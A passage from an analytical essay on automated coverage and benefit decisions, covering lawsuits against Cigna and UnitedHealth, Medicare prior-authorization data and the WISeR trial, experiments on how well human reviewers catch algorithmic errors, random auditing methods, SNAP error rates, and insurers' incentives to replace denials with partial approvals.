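Members of employer health plans sued Cigna in California in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed several claims, including those for the unpaid benefits. It let some plaintiffs continue to argue that Cigna had competed unfairly and breached its fiduciary duty to run the plans in their members' interests. Judge Dale Drozd allowed this in light of Cigna's own requirement that a human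 doctor evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its reply to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The California case is moving slowly. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The stipulation proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. When the stipulation was filed, more than three years after the first report, the court had not decided whether a batch signature counts as a doctor's review. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

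### The lawsuit over nH Predict

A second lawsuit concerns software much closer to the hip patient's case. The software, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving the hospital. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of their insurance agreements.

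The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that people who appealed its denials won 90% of the time. Many accounts misquote this as a claim that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) correctly limits the figure to appeals, reporting that litigation filings allege it for some automated denial tools. If patients appealed 100 of 1,000 denials and won 90 times, nobody would have re-examined the other 900. No court has found even the figure for appeals to be true.

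The remaining claims against UnitedHealth concern its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to cover only whether the software had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

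The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to 14 September. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defense against claims that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

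In both lawsuits, the insurers' own promises of human judgment have given patients something to enforce. But that benefit comes years too late for someone who needed rehabilitation in the week after surgery.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage has the best long-run figures on prior authorization. Its insurers made 52.8 million decisions in 2024 and fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests (7.7%), according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About 27% of those refusals were partial. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. Appeals therefore changed the result for about 380,000 requests, or 9% of all refusals.

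The rate is much higher for the kind of care the hip patient needs than it is overall. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes two reports by the federal health department's inspector general. The table converts the reports' percentages, and those for all services, into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Care requested | Refused | Appealed | Approved on appeal |
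|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 77 | 9 | 7 |
| Skilled nursing facility | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 540 | 167 | 72 |
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 |

Insurers refused more than half of the requests for stays in rehabilitation hospitals, for which Medicare pays $24,000 on average. A refusal delayed the requested care by an average of five or six days, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in the hospital.

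Insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility refusals that people appealed. A clinician should have reviewed any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issued it, so this looks like a serious failure of sign-off, though doctors may have supplied missing documents on appeal, or insurers may have conceded for strategic reasons. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore refuse freely and concede to almost anyone who appeals.

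Reversal rates on appeal also differ widely among insurers under the same federal rule. In 2024, Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials and Centene reversed 95.5%. Requiring a clinician's review evidently leaves room for very different practices.

An insurer's refusal rate also depends on how often it requires authorization. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests and Elevance 4.2%, but Elevance received three times as many requests per member, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members.

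### Insurers' first public reports

In 2026, a federal rule required many insurers to publish their prior authorization figures for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for the largest insurers in three markets. These figures cover non-urgent requests and exclude prescription drugs.

| Market | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
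|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 67% and the previous year's 80.7% cover different insurers and requests, so they do not show that reversals in Medicare Advantage fell. Refusals did not necessarily rise from 7.7% to 12% either. KFF weighted the newer results by membership, which gives more influence to an insurer like UnitedHealth that has many members but few requests per member.

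Medicare Advantage insurers reverse more of their refusals on appeal than insurers in other markets do. Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends every refusal that an insurer upholds to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look harder at a refusal when someone first appeals it, which may explain the higher reversal rate. If so, the prospect of outside review improves internal review in a way that a signature requirement does not, but only for people who appeal.

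The median request was answered in about a day in all three markets, so routine requests rarely wait long. But insurers don't have to publish the slowest times, the number of requests, or separate results for each type of care. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or refuse using AI and similar technology. Without those figures, outsiders can't compare refusals that began with software to refusals that began with a nurse.

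### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization before 1 January 2026, when it began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including spinal injections and skin substitutes for wounds. Spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, so wrongful approvals were a real problem.

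Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests. A doctor may either ask for approval in advance or provide the treatment and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. Medicare's regular contractors still issue the payment or denial, but they must follow the companies' findings. In a decision reprinted in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the Government Accountability Office concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies.

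*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that a human clinician must review every denial under WISeR. The program therefore combines human review of denials only with an unusual form of pay. The regular contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, but the WISeR companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal.

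Medicare also adjusts the companies' pay for quality, but a poor score cuts their payment rate by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing the government. Suppose a company earns 10% of the savings on a $5,000 procedure. It would earn $500 from a denial that stands, or at least $450 with a poor score, and nothing from an approval. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials and won 29% of those appeals. At those rates, a WISeR company would lose its payment on fewer than 2% of its denials. It would also earn nothing from requests it approved after a doctor resubmitted them, which probably restrains it more than appeals do.

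Some evidence suggests that people corrected the software's output. In Texas, approvals rose from 62% of requests at first to 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited in EFF's lawsuit and reported by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). On those figures, for every 100 requests, people approved 22 of the 38 that the system had not approved at first. Some doctors may have sent further records in the meantime, so the software was not necessarily wrong each time. Even so, this review was very different from Cigna's batch sign-offs.

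EFF compares the 84% with a 92% approval rate in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because officials chose the WISeR services for being prone to waste. Traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programs, which also cover suspect services, approved about 77% of requests in 2024. The director of the office running the trial said he expected some difference at the outset, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

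Results elsewhere look worse. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington, denied more than it approved. Some refusals contradicted the medical file. Local News Matters describes a reviewer who refused spinal surgery because of numbness, although a radiologist in Tulsa had recorded four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor who asked for a neck injection received a denial about the middle of the back. The doctors suspect that AI garbled the records. The head of the company that handles Oklahoma said he had not heard of any such errors. A clinician who compared the denial with the file should have caught these mistakes, whether a person or AI made them.

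Delay has caused at least as much trouble as denial. The companies are supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. In February, officials told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter. The University of Washington's hospitals reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, according to the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. The same report describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old with severe back pain. The program refused him a spinal injection, then approved it more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime, he could not drive or leave the house.

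Much of the delay came from a rushed launch rather than from AI or cautious clinicians. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio's requests, warned officials that its software would not be ready and said it would automatically approve every request until it was. That plan would have prevented wrongful denials but left Medicare with no protection against wrongful approvals. Innovaccer's portal was still not working in early February.

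The trial's future is uncertain. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A spending bill that would end the trial's funding has stalled, and the temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December.

### The industry's pledge

In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a six-part pledge to improve prior authorization. In one part, they affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request refused for clinical reasons. The insurers described this as their existing practice, so this commitment added no new check. It also set no minimum time or standard for the review.

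*Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that a year later, some insurers said they would not make all the promised changes, and some declined to sign an updated pledge. AHIP, the industry's trade group, said health plans had eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, an 11% reduction. Representative Greg Murphy, a physician who took part in the original announcement, said the pledge had "no teeth".

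Dropping an authorization requirement can help patients more than reviewing refusals does, because it removes both the wait and the risk of a wrongful denial. But if insurers had approved nearly all of those 6.5 million requests anyway, the change saved doctors paperwork and hardly affected the number of refusals. Massachusetts has gone further. After examining insurers' data by type of care, it banned prior authorization for many services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved.

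### Have the state laws reduced denials?

Insurers' new public reports don't show what human sign-off on denials has achieved. They cover 2025, the first year of California's law, but their marketplace figures exclude states that run their own marketplaces, including California. Texas uses the federal marketplace, but its law applies only to plans issued or renewed from January 2026 on. The rules in Washington and several other states are newer still.

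A reasonable test would follow the same insurer in Texas and in a state without such a law, before and after the change. This is impossible for insurers that report only national averages, as some do. A lower refusal rate alone would not prove success, because an insurer could lower its rate by requiring authorization for more routine care, or by granting part of each request without counting those as refusals. Researchers would also need the number of refusals per member, the results for each type of care, and a sample of files re-examined by independent clinicians.

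### The limits that ERISA sets

State laws also don't cover a large group of patients. ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans. States may still regulate insurance companies, so their rules on AI can apply when an employer buys insurance for its workers. They generally can't apply when the employer pays the claims itself and hires a company such as Cigna only to administer them. Most workers with health coverage through a private employer are in these self-funded plans. KFF notes that no public data exist on how the plans use prior authorization.

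Two hip patients in California could therefore have the same surgeon and administrator but different rights. State law requires a clinician to decide any refusal for the patient whose employer bought insurance. The other patient depends on federal rules, which require the plan to consult a health professional on appeals of medical refusals but do not clearly require it for the original decision.

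ERISA also limits what patients can win in court. A successful claimant usually receives the benefit the plan should have paid, perhaps with legal fees, but not compensation for the harm the refusal caused. If the worst a plan can expect from wrongly refusing a $350 test is having to pay the $350 later, the law does little to discourage the refusal.

The law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes a way around the limits Monahan describes. States would regulate the software as a product, much as the federal government regulates risky medical devices. A company would have to prove that its coverage algorithm works before selling it, then monitor its results in use. Specialist state offices would enforce the rules, and patients could sue. Oliva argues that because these duties would fall on the software company and not on the health plan, courts could treat them like other product-safety laws, which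 ERISA does not override.

Oliva admits that courts might disagree. In that case, the rules would leave out only the self-funded plans and still cover policies that employers buy from insurers, state and local government plans, church plans, Medicaid insurers and Medicare Advantage. It is doubtful that they would cover Medicare Advantage, though, because a separate federal law overrides most state rules for those plans. If the hip patient is over 65 and in a private Medicare plan, states would probably have to win a second legal argument before they could test the software used on that patient.

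## Do human reviewers correct errors, and how can the errors be counted?

Insurers' figures show how often a reviewer or an appeal changed a result, but not how often the change was right. Measuring that requires knowing the correct answer in each case. In experiments where researchers knew the correct answers, participants missed many of the software's mistakes and also rejected much of its sound advice.

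### Caseworkers advised by a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organizations in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the program's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions in advance, from 53% for the worst chatbot to 100% for the best.

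Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right. Those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time got 76%, but they would have scored at least 20 points higher if they had copied all its answers.

The results are worse for questions where the chatbot sometimes gave a wrong suggestion. Without the chatbot, caseworkers got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised accuracy to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20%. So caseworkers corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions and rejected 27% of the right ones. On easy questions, which most of the control group could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

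The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed it about equally often whatever its quality. They also spent no longer on each question than the control group did, a median of about 37 seconds.

A state eligibility worker would probably do better than the participants, who advise clients on a dozen or more programs and don't decide SNAP claims. The researchers had also asked the participants not to look anything up. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that state agencies commonly make, though those are the mistakes a reviewer is supposed to catch.

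### Hiring and lending

In a larger experiment, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory model. They recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done in an arithmetic task or repaid money in a lending game.

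A third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a model that used both and favored men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had.

Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

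This weak influence still changed whom people chose. People deciding alone slightly favored women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory model they favored men. A low rate of agreement with the software therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are protecting anyone from its bias.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A medical director who works for an insurer may well do the same. Participants also asked for guidance on when to override the model and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Reviewers of refusals seldom get that feedback.

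Other people have deferred to software much more. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people chose applicants from different racial groups at equal rates without AI, but with a biased model, they chose the applicants it favored up to 90% of the time. With results as different as 55% and 90%, a legislature can't safely assume that a figure from one setting holds in another.

Overriding the software can also do harm. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites research on American judges who received algorithmic sentencing recommendations and often overruled them to the defendant's disadvantage. If the judges had followed the recommendations, far fewer people would have gone to prison, with no loss of public safety. Reviewers of automated approvals could make a similar mistake and refuse people whom the software had rightly approved.

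### A trial in child protection

People did much better in a field trial that Grimon and Mills ran in an American county (*Better Together?*, 2025). When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. In a random selection of the trial's 4,681 cases, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of entering foster care. Teams did not have to use the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

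Children in cases where the team had a score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in other cases. The teams with scores ordered no more investigations overall, but they chose better which families to visit. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The researchers could not test this directly because the law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide a group of cases alone.

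The social workers had an advantage over most reviewers of benefit claims. The score used only past records, while the social workers also had the new allegation, could ask whether the family's situation had changed, and discussed each case together. A clinician who works alone from the same file as the software can add judgment but no new information.

### Order, effort and time

Reviewers defer less to software if they decide before seeing its answer, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). In the hip patient's case, the clinician would read the request and record a decision before seeing the software's proposal. A second clinician could settle any disagreement. This kind of review takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, so an insurer has a reason to show the clinician a drafted refusal instead, and none of the insurance statutes described earlier forbids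 that.

Explaining the software's answer works less reliably. According to the same summary, explanations can make people rely on software too much, and they help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. Walter describes an experiment in which a simple explanation helped more people notice that an algorithm was biased. But *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It is probably easier to notice that an algorithm is biased than to know which of its recommendations to reject.

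The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Many review screens require a written justification for disagreeing with the system but only one click for agreeing. An agency could remove this difference in effort by requiring written reasons for both.

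The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, cites one study in which hurried people relied on automation more and another in which they relied on it less. It is therefore debatable whether a reviewer needs five minutes or ten, but the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal was clearly too short.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

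In a 2022 critique, Ben Green, an American scholar, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. If so, the policies may do harm, because an agency can adopt flawed software by promising that a person will catch its mistakes, then blame that person when they don't. Green proposes that the agency first justify using the software at all and show evidence that its reviewers can oversee it. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

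The chatbot and hiring experiments support the claim about people's abilities. The child-protection trial is the strongest evidence against it, since the social workers used an imperfect score well. The Parliament Magazine article says that oversight sometimes works and often fails, and concludes that European law should require tests of it, which is close to Green's remedy.

The claim that review rules legitimize bad software is harder to judge. A defender of the rules could say that agencies would buy the software anyway, so abolishing the rules would only remove the reviewer. A review requirement also gives people a rule to enforce in court, as in the lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth. Green could answer that the public would not have accepted the software without the promise of a reviewer. Whether that is true probably varies from case to case. Australia's government automated debt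 collection while an official still formally endorsed each result, but no one can know whether it would have dropped the plan without that formality.

Green's demand for evidence is justified even if the legitimizing effect is small, because a state that pays for human review ought to know whether the reviewers improve decisions.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

From 2003 to 2016, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a federal agency that decides appeals over veterans' benefits, randomly picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The random selection let researchers test the program.

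The Board chose drafts for review at random, so the reviewed cases should otherwise have been much like the rest. That makes the comparison far stronger than Michigan's, where the cases that staff handled may have differed from those left to the software. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases and found that review had no appreciable effect on how many decisions were appealed or reversed.

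The attorneys were skilled and the judges received their memoranda in time, so the explanation probably lies in the Board's aims for the program. The Board used the reviews to calculate its own accuracy rate, so every error the attorneys recorded made it look worse. The researchers concluded from internal documents that this use of the reviews conflicted with correcting errors. In a later article, the same team (Ames and colleagues) wrote that the Board had used the program to placate Congress and other overseers "with the appearance of accuracy". David Ames had headed the Board's quality review office.

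No algorithm was involved, but this is what Green warns about. Officials could point to a review, but veterans were no better off. However, the study's results would not show corrections in cases that nobody would have appealed. An agency could avoid the Board's conflict of interest by having one group correct the drafts and an independent group measure how many are wrong.

### What appeals can reveal

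Many agencies and insurers never measure their errors and cite the results of appeals instead. Suppose an insurer refuses 100 requests, and patients appeal ten of the refusals and win eight. If every appeal reached the right result, eight of those ten refusals were wrong, but nobody has checked the other 90. The insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 8%, if all 90 were right, to 98%, if all 90 were wrong.

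The range is just as wide with real figures. Medicare Advantage's appeal results for 2024 are consistent with anywhere from 9% to 98% of its refusals being wrong, and even the 9% may include refusals that were reversed because of new evidence.

Assumptions can narrow the range. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If unappealed refusals are wrong no more often than appealed ones, the upper limit in the example falls from 98% to 80%. But this assumption may fail for the people who most need protection. A patient who is very ill or can't understand the letter may have an excellent case and never appeal.

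An error rate based on appeals can also fall when the insurer has become worse. If the insurer makes its appeal form so long that only two of the 100 patients finish it, and both win, the proven error rate drops from 8% to 2%, even though the insurer has refused the same requests.

Approvals are so seldom contested that appeals usually reveal nothing about them, and the possible error rate runs from 0% to 100%.

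### Auditing both kinds of decision

A random audit avoids this problem because chance, not the claimant, determines which cases get a second look. Ideally, the auditor decides each case without knowing the original outcome, for the same reason a reviewer shouldn't see the software's answer first.

Suppose an agency audits 1,000 approvals and finds 3% of them wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is:

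1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.011

The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the program, so a thousand audits give about the same precision for an agency that approves two million claims as for one that approves 50,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

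The agency should sample approvals and denials separately. If it approves 90% of claims and draws 1,000 decisions from the whole pool, it will get only about 100 denials. If 20% of those denials are wrong, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points. With 500 denials, it would be 3.5 points. Unemployment agencies must audit at least 150 denials on each ground, which at that error rate gives a margin of more than six points, small enough to detect a serious problem but too large to detect a modest improvement.

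An audit can also measure the reviewers, provided that the agency keeps a record of what the software proposed before anyone reviewed it. Imagine that auditors re-examine 1,000 refusals that the software proposed and a person then reviewed:

| | Reviewer upheld the refusal | Reviewer overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor finds the refusal was right | 833 | 17 |
| Auditor finds the refusal was wrong | 90 | 60 |

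The reviewers overturned 77 refusals, or 7.7%. An agency without an audit would know only that figure, and could not tell from it how accurate the software was or how careful the reviewers were. The audit shows that the reviewers corrected 40% of the wrongful refusals and wrongly overturned 2% of the correct ones. The discussion of *Mathews* had to assume those two rates to work out whether review was worth its cost.

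The method works only if the auditor can find the right answer. In a benefits program, the auditor can usually find it using fixed rules and pay records. In hiring, people may not agree on what a fair result is. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that for now only expert testimony could prove in court that a reviewer had deferred too much to software. Requests for medical treatment fall between these two cases. Two honest physicians may disagree about whether the hip patient needs fourteen days in a rehabilitation hospital, so an audit of such cases should use more than one physician and report how often they disagreed.

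Grimon and Mills didn't need an auditor's opinion because they used hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. An insurance regulator could similarly count the patients who returned to hospital after a refusal. This count would not show which refusals were wrong, because some patients would have returned anyway. It would be much more informative if the regulator assigned cases to different kinds of review at random and compared the groups.

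### The recommendation of 1973

The idea of checking a whole program's decisions, not only the disputed ones, is over fifty years old. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. In 1973, three years after *Goldberg v. Kelly* extended the right to a hearing, it recommended that agencies set up quality assurance systems to test whether decisions on claims for public benefits and compensation were accurate, prompt and fair. Jerry Mashaw, who later criticized the *Mathews* test, did the research for the recommendation. In a 1974 article, he argued that hearings could not keep such programs accurate because so few claimants asked for them, and that good management should count as part of due process.

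Mashaw later asked how much an agency should spend on such checks. In 1980, a Social Security disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average, and the agency spent less than $500 on deciding one. If wrongly paying $30,000 is as great a loss as wrongly withholding it, improving accuracy by one percentage point is worth $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on each decision. Mashaw (1980) pointed out in *How Much of What Quality?* that the calculation depends on this assumption, which Posner had also questioned for laws meant to compensate people.

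Mashaw also thought that an agency should weigh errors as well as count them. Disability is a matter of degree, although the decision is yes or no. Refusing someone who can barely move is a grave mistake, while refusing a borderline applicant with back pain does society little harm, and reviewers might not agree that it was a mistake. By this reasoning, auditors who find that 3% of decisions were wrong should also report how many of those cases were close, because two programs with the same error rate could do very different amounts of harm.

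ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) warns agencies not to judge quality by appeals alone, because appealed cases may not represent the rest. Random sampling covers all kinds of cases, but reviewers spend much of their time on decisions with no errors. Targeting suspicious cases finds more errors per hour but may miss kinds of error that nobody suspected. The report suggests combining methods and says reviewers should be protected from pressure by the people whose work they check.

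### How SNAP counts its errors

SNAP, the federal food assistance program, has one of the largest audits of this kind, and it is an example of a government measuring both errors but charging states for only one. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households that receive assistance. State auditors reread each file, interview the household again and collect new evidence. States examine about 50,000 cases a year in total, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) checks about half of those again, according to a June 2026 news report, FOX 4's *USDA*. The second check makes it harder for a state to overlook its own mistakes.

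The SNAP payment error rate is the total dollars a state overpaid and underpaid, divided by all the benefits it issued. Small differences don't count, and in 2024 the limit was $56. In fiscal year 2023, states' overpayments were 10.03% of benefits and their underpayments were 1.64%, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Fiscal Year 2023 SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2024). The rate covers honest mistakes by officials and households and is not a measure of fraud.

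The formula counts a $100 overpayment and a $100 underpayment equally, so it gives no extra weight to the household's loss. Underpaying a family by $200 a month adds $200 to a state's errors, but wrongly denying that family all benefits adds nothing, because the sample contains only households that receive benefits.

USDA measures errors in denials separately, with its case and procedural error rate. Auditors sample cases in which the state refused, ended or suspended benefits, and in 2023 they found errors in 44.5% of them. The measure covers late decisions, faulty procedures and unclear letters as well as incorrect denials, so the rate is not the share of denials that were incorrect, although some accounts treat it that way. Ho and colleagues accurately write in *Evaluation as Due Process* that the state had decided nearly half of the denials improperly or without adequate notice.

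According to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, and the auditors had too little information to judge another 2%. The procedural faults matter too. In 7% of cases the state sent no notice, and a household that never hears of a refusal is unlikely to appeal it.

The two rates for 2024 differ greatly between states:

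| | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 4.47% | 18.14% |
| United States | 10.93% | 43.81% |
| Georgia | 15.6% | 82.30% |

The Wisconsin and national figures come from Wisconsin DHS's *Federal Fiscal Year (FFY) 24 FoodShare Quality Control Data* (2025). Georgia had the country's third-highest payment error rate, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia had third highest SNAP payment error rate in country in 2024* (2025), and the highest error rate for denials, according to NCDHHS's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024*. Wisconsin did comparatively well on both, so a state can pay accurately without mishandling denials.

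### Only one of the two rates costs states money

A state with a payment error rate of 6% or more already has to give USDA a plan for improvement. From October 2027, the 2025 federal budget law also requires it to pay a share of the cost of its SNAP benefits, which starts at 5% and rises with the error rate. Some states could owe hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more, according to *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). The charge depends only on the payment error rate. States face no similar charge for errors in denials, for which USDA offers training and technical help.

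This gives states a reason to refuse difficult cases. Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits a year and makes $62 million in payment errors, a rate of 6.2%. Recipients with irregular earnings get $20 million of the benefits but account for $5 million of the errors. If the state finds reasons to drop them all, its errors fall to $57 million out of $980 million, or 5.8%, and it avoids a charge of about $50 million, even if nearly everyone it dropped was eligible. Those wrongful denials would raise only the rate that carries no charge. Chohlas-Wood reports that some states have considered restricting eligibility, or leaving SNAP altogether, to avoid the new costs.

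A better response is to check payments before they go out. Several states have an experienced worker review selected approvals, and one state that Chohlas-Wood describes expected this to cut its payment error rate by about a quarter. Its reviewers checked only income, which took less than five minutes per case. Like Social Security's disability reviews, these checks cover approvals but not denials.

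Chohlas-Wood used SNAP's audit records to simulate how AI might help with these checks. In one version, a statistical model picked the riskiest cases and a reviewer searched them for mistakes. In another, AI also flagged specific discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the pay slip. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using both.

That result depends on assumptions about software that no state has yet tested for this purpose. The simulated AI flagged 80% of the errors that were visible in the file, and 80% of its flags were correct. Reviewers then fixed 80% of the real errors it had flagged, and they could not introduce an error by changing a correct payment. This last assumption may be wrong, because the Los Angeles caseworkers rejected 27% of the chatbot's correct suggestions. A state could measure how often its reviewers introduce errors by auditing a random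 sample of the cases they changed.

States could check denials in the same way. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and catches half of the wrongful denials. At the 2023 error rate of 17%, checking 100 denials would take about 33 hours and restore food assistance to eight or nine households. The checks would not lower the state's payment error rate and might raise it slightly, because those households would now be in the sample.

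## Can a denial be presented as an approval?

A rule that requires human review only of refusals gives payers a reason to grant part of a request instead of refusing it. Benefits agencies, insurers and lenders all make decisions that give people less than they needed but that the law may not treat as denials. It is much harder to show that any of them does this to escape human review, because most of the documented practices have another explanation. The insurer Aetna has probably come closest to doing so, by approving hospital stays that it used to refuse and paying a lower rate for them.

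### When a smaller approval pays better

Suppose an insurer receives a $1,000 claim, and a person must review any denial at a cost of $50. Let k be the share of the savings from denials that survives review and appeal. Denying the claim then saves the insurer, on average:

**$1,000 × k − $50**

Approving the claim at $700 saves $300 with no review, which is more than denial saves whenever k is below 0.35.

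| k | Insurer saves by denying | Insurer saves by paying $700 | Claimant's average payment after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0 | $300 | $950 |
| 0.20 | $150 | $300 | $800 |
| 0.35 | $300 | $300 | $650 |
| 0.90 | $850 | $300 | $100 |

The value of k is low when reviewers are careful and most claims are valid, so the insurer gains most from cutting payments on claims it should have paid in full. At k = 0.05 it gains nothing by denying a claim, so if the law treated the $300 cut as a denial, the insurer might as well pay the full $1,000.

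An insurer with careless reviewers has less to gain from partial approvals. In Medicare Advantage, appeals changed the result of about 9% of denials in 2024. If reviewers signed every denial and appeals changed the same 9%, k would be about 0.91 and a denial would save the insurer $860. Careful review lowers k, and expensive review makes partial approval attractive at higher values of k. If a review cost $500, paying $700 would save the insurer more than a denial whenever k was below 0.80. A legislature that strengthens review of denials but exempts partial approvals therefore gives insurers more reason to relabel denials as partial approvals.

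Many partial approvals are proper, because people sometimes ask for more than they are entitled to. A compromise can also suit both sides. At k = 0.32, the insurer saves $270 by denying the claim and $300 by paying $700. The claimant would receive an average of $680 after a denial, perhaps months later, so the $700 is better for them too.

### Fewer hours of home care in Arkansas

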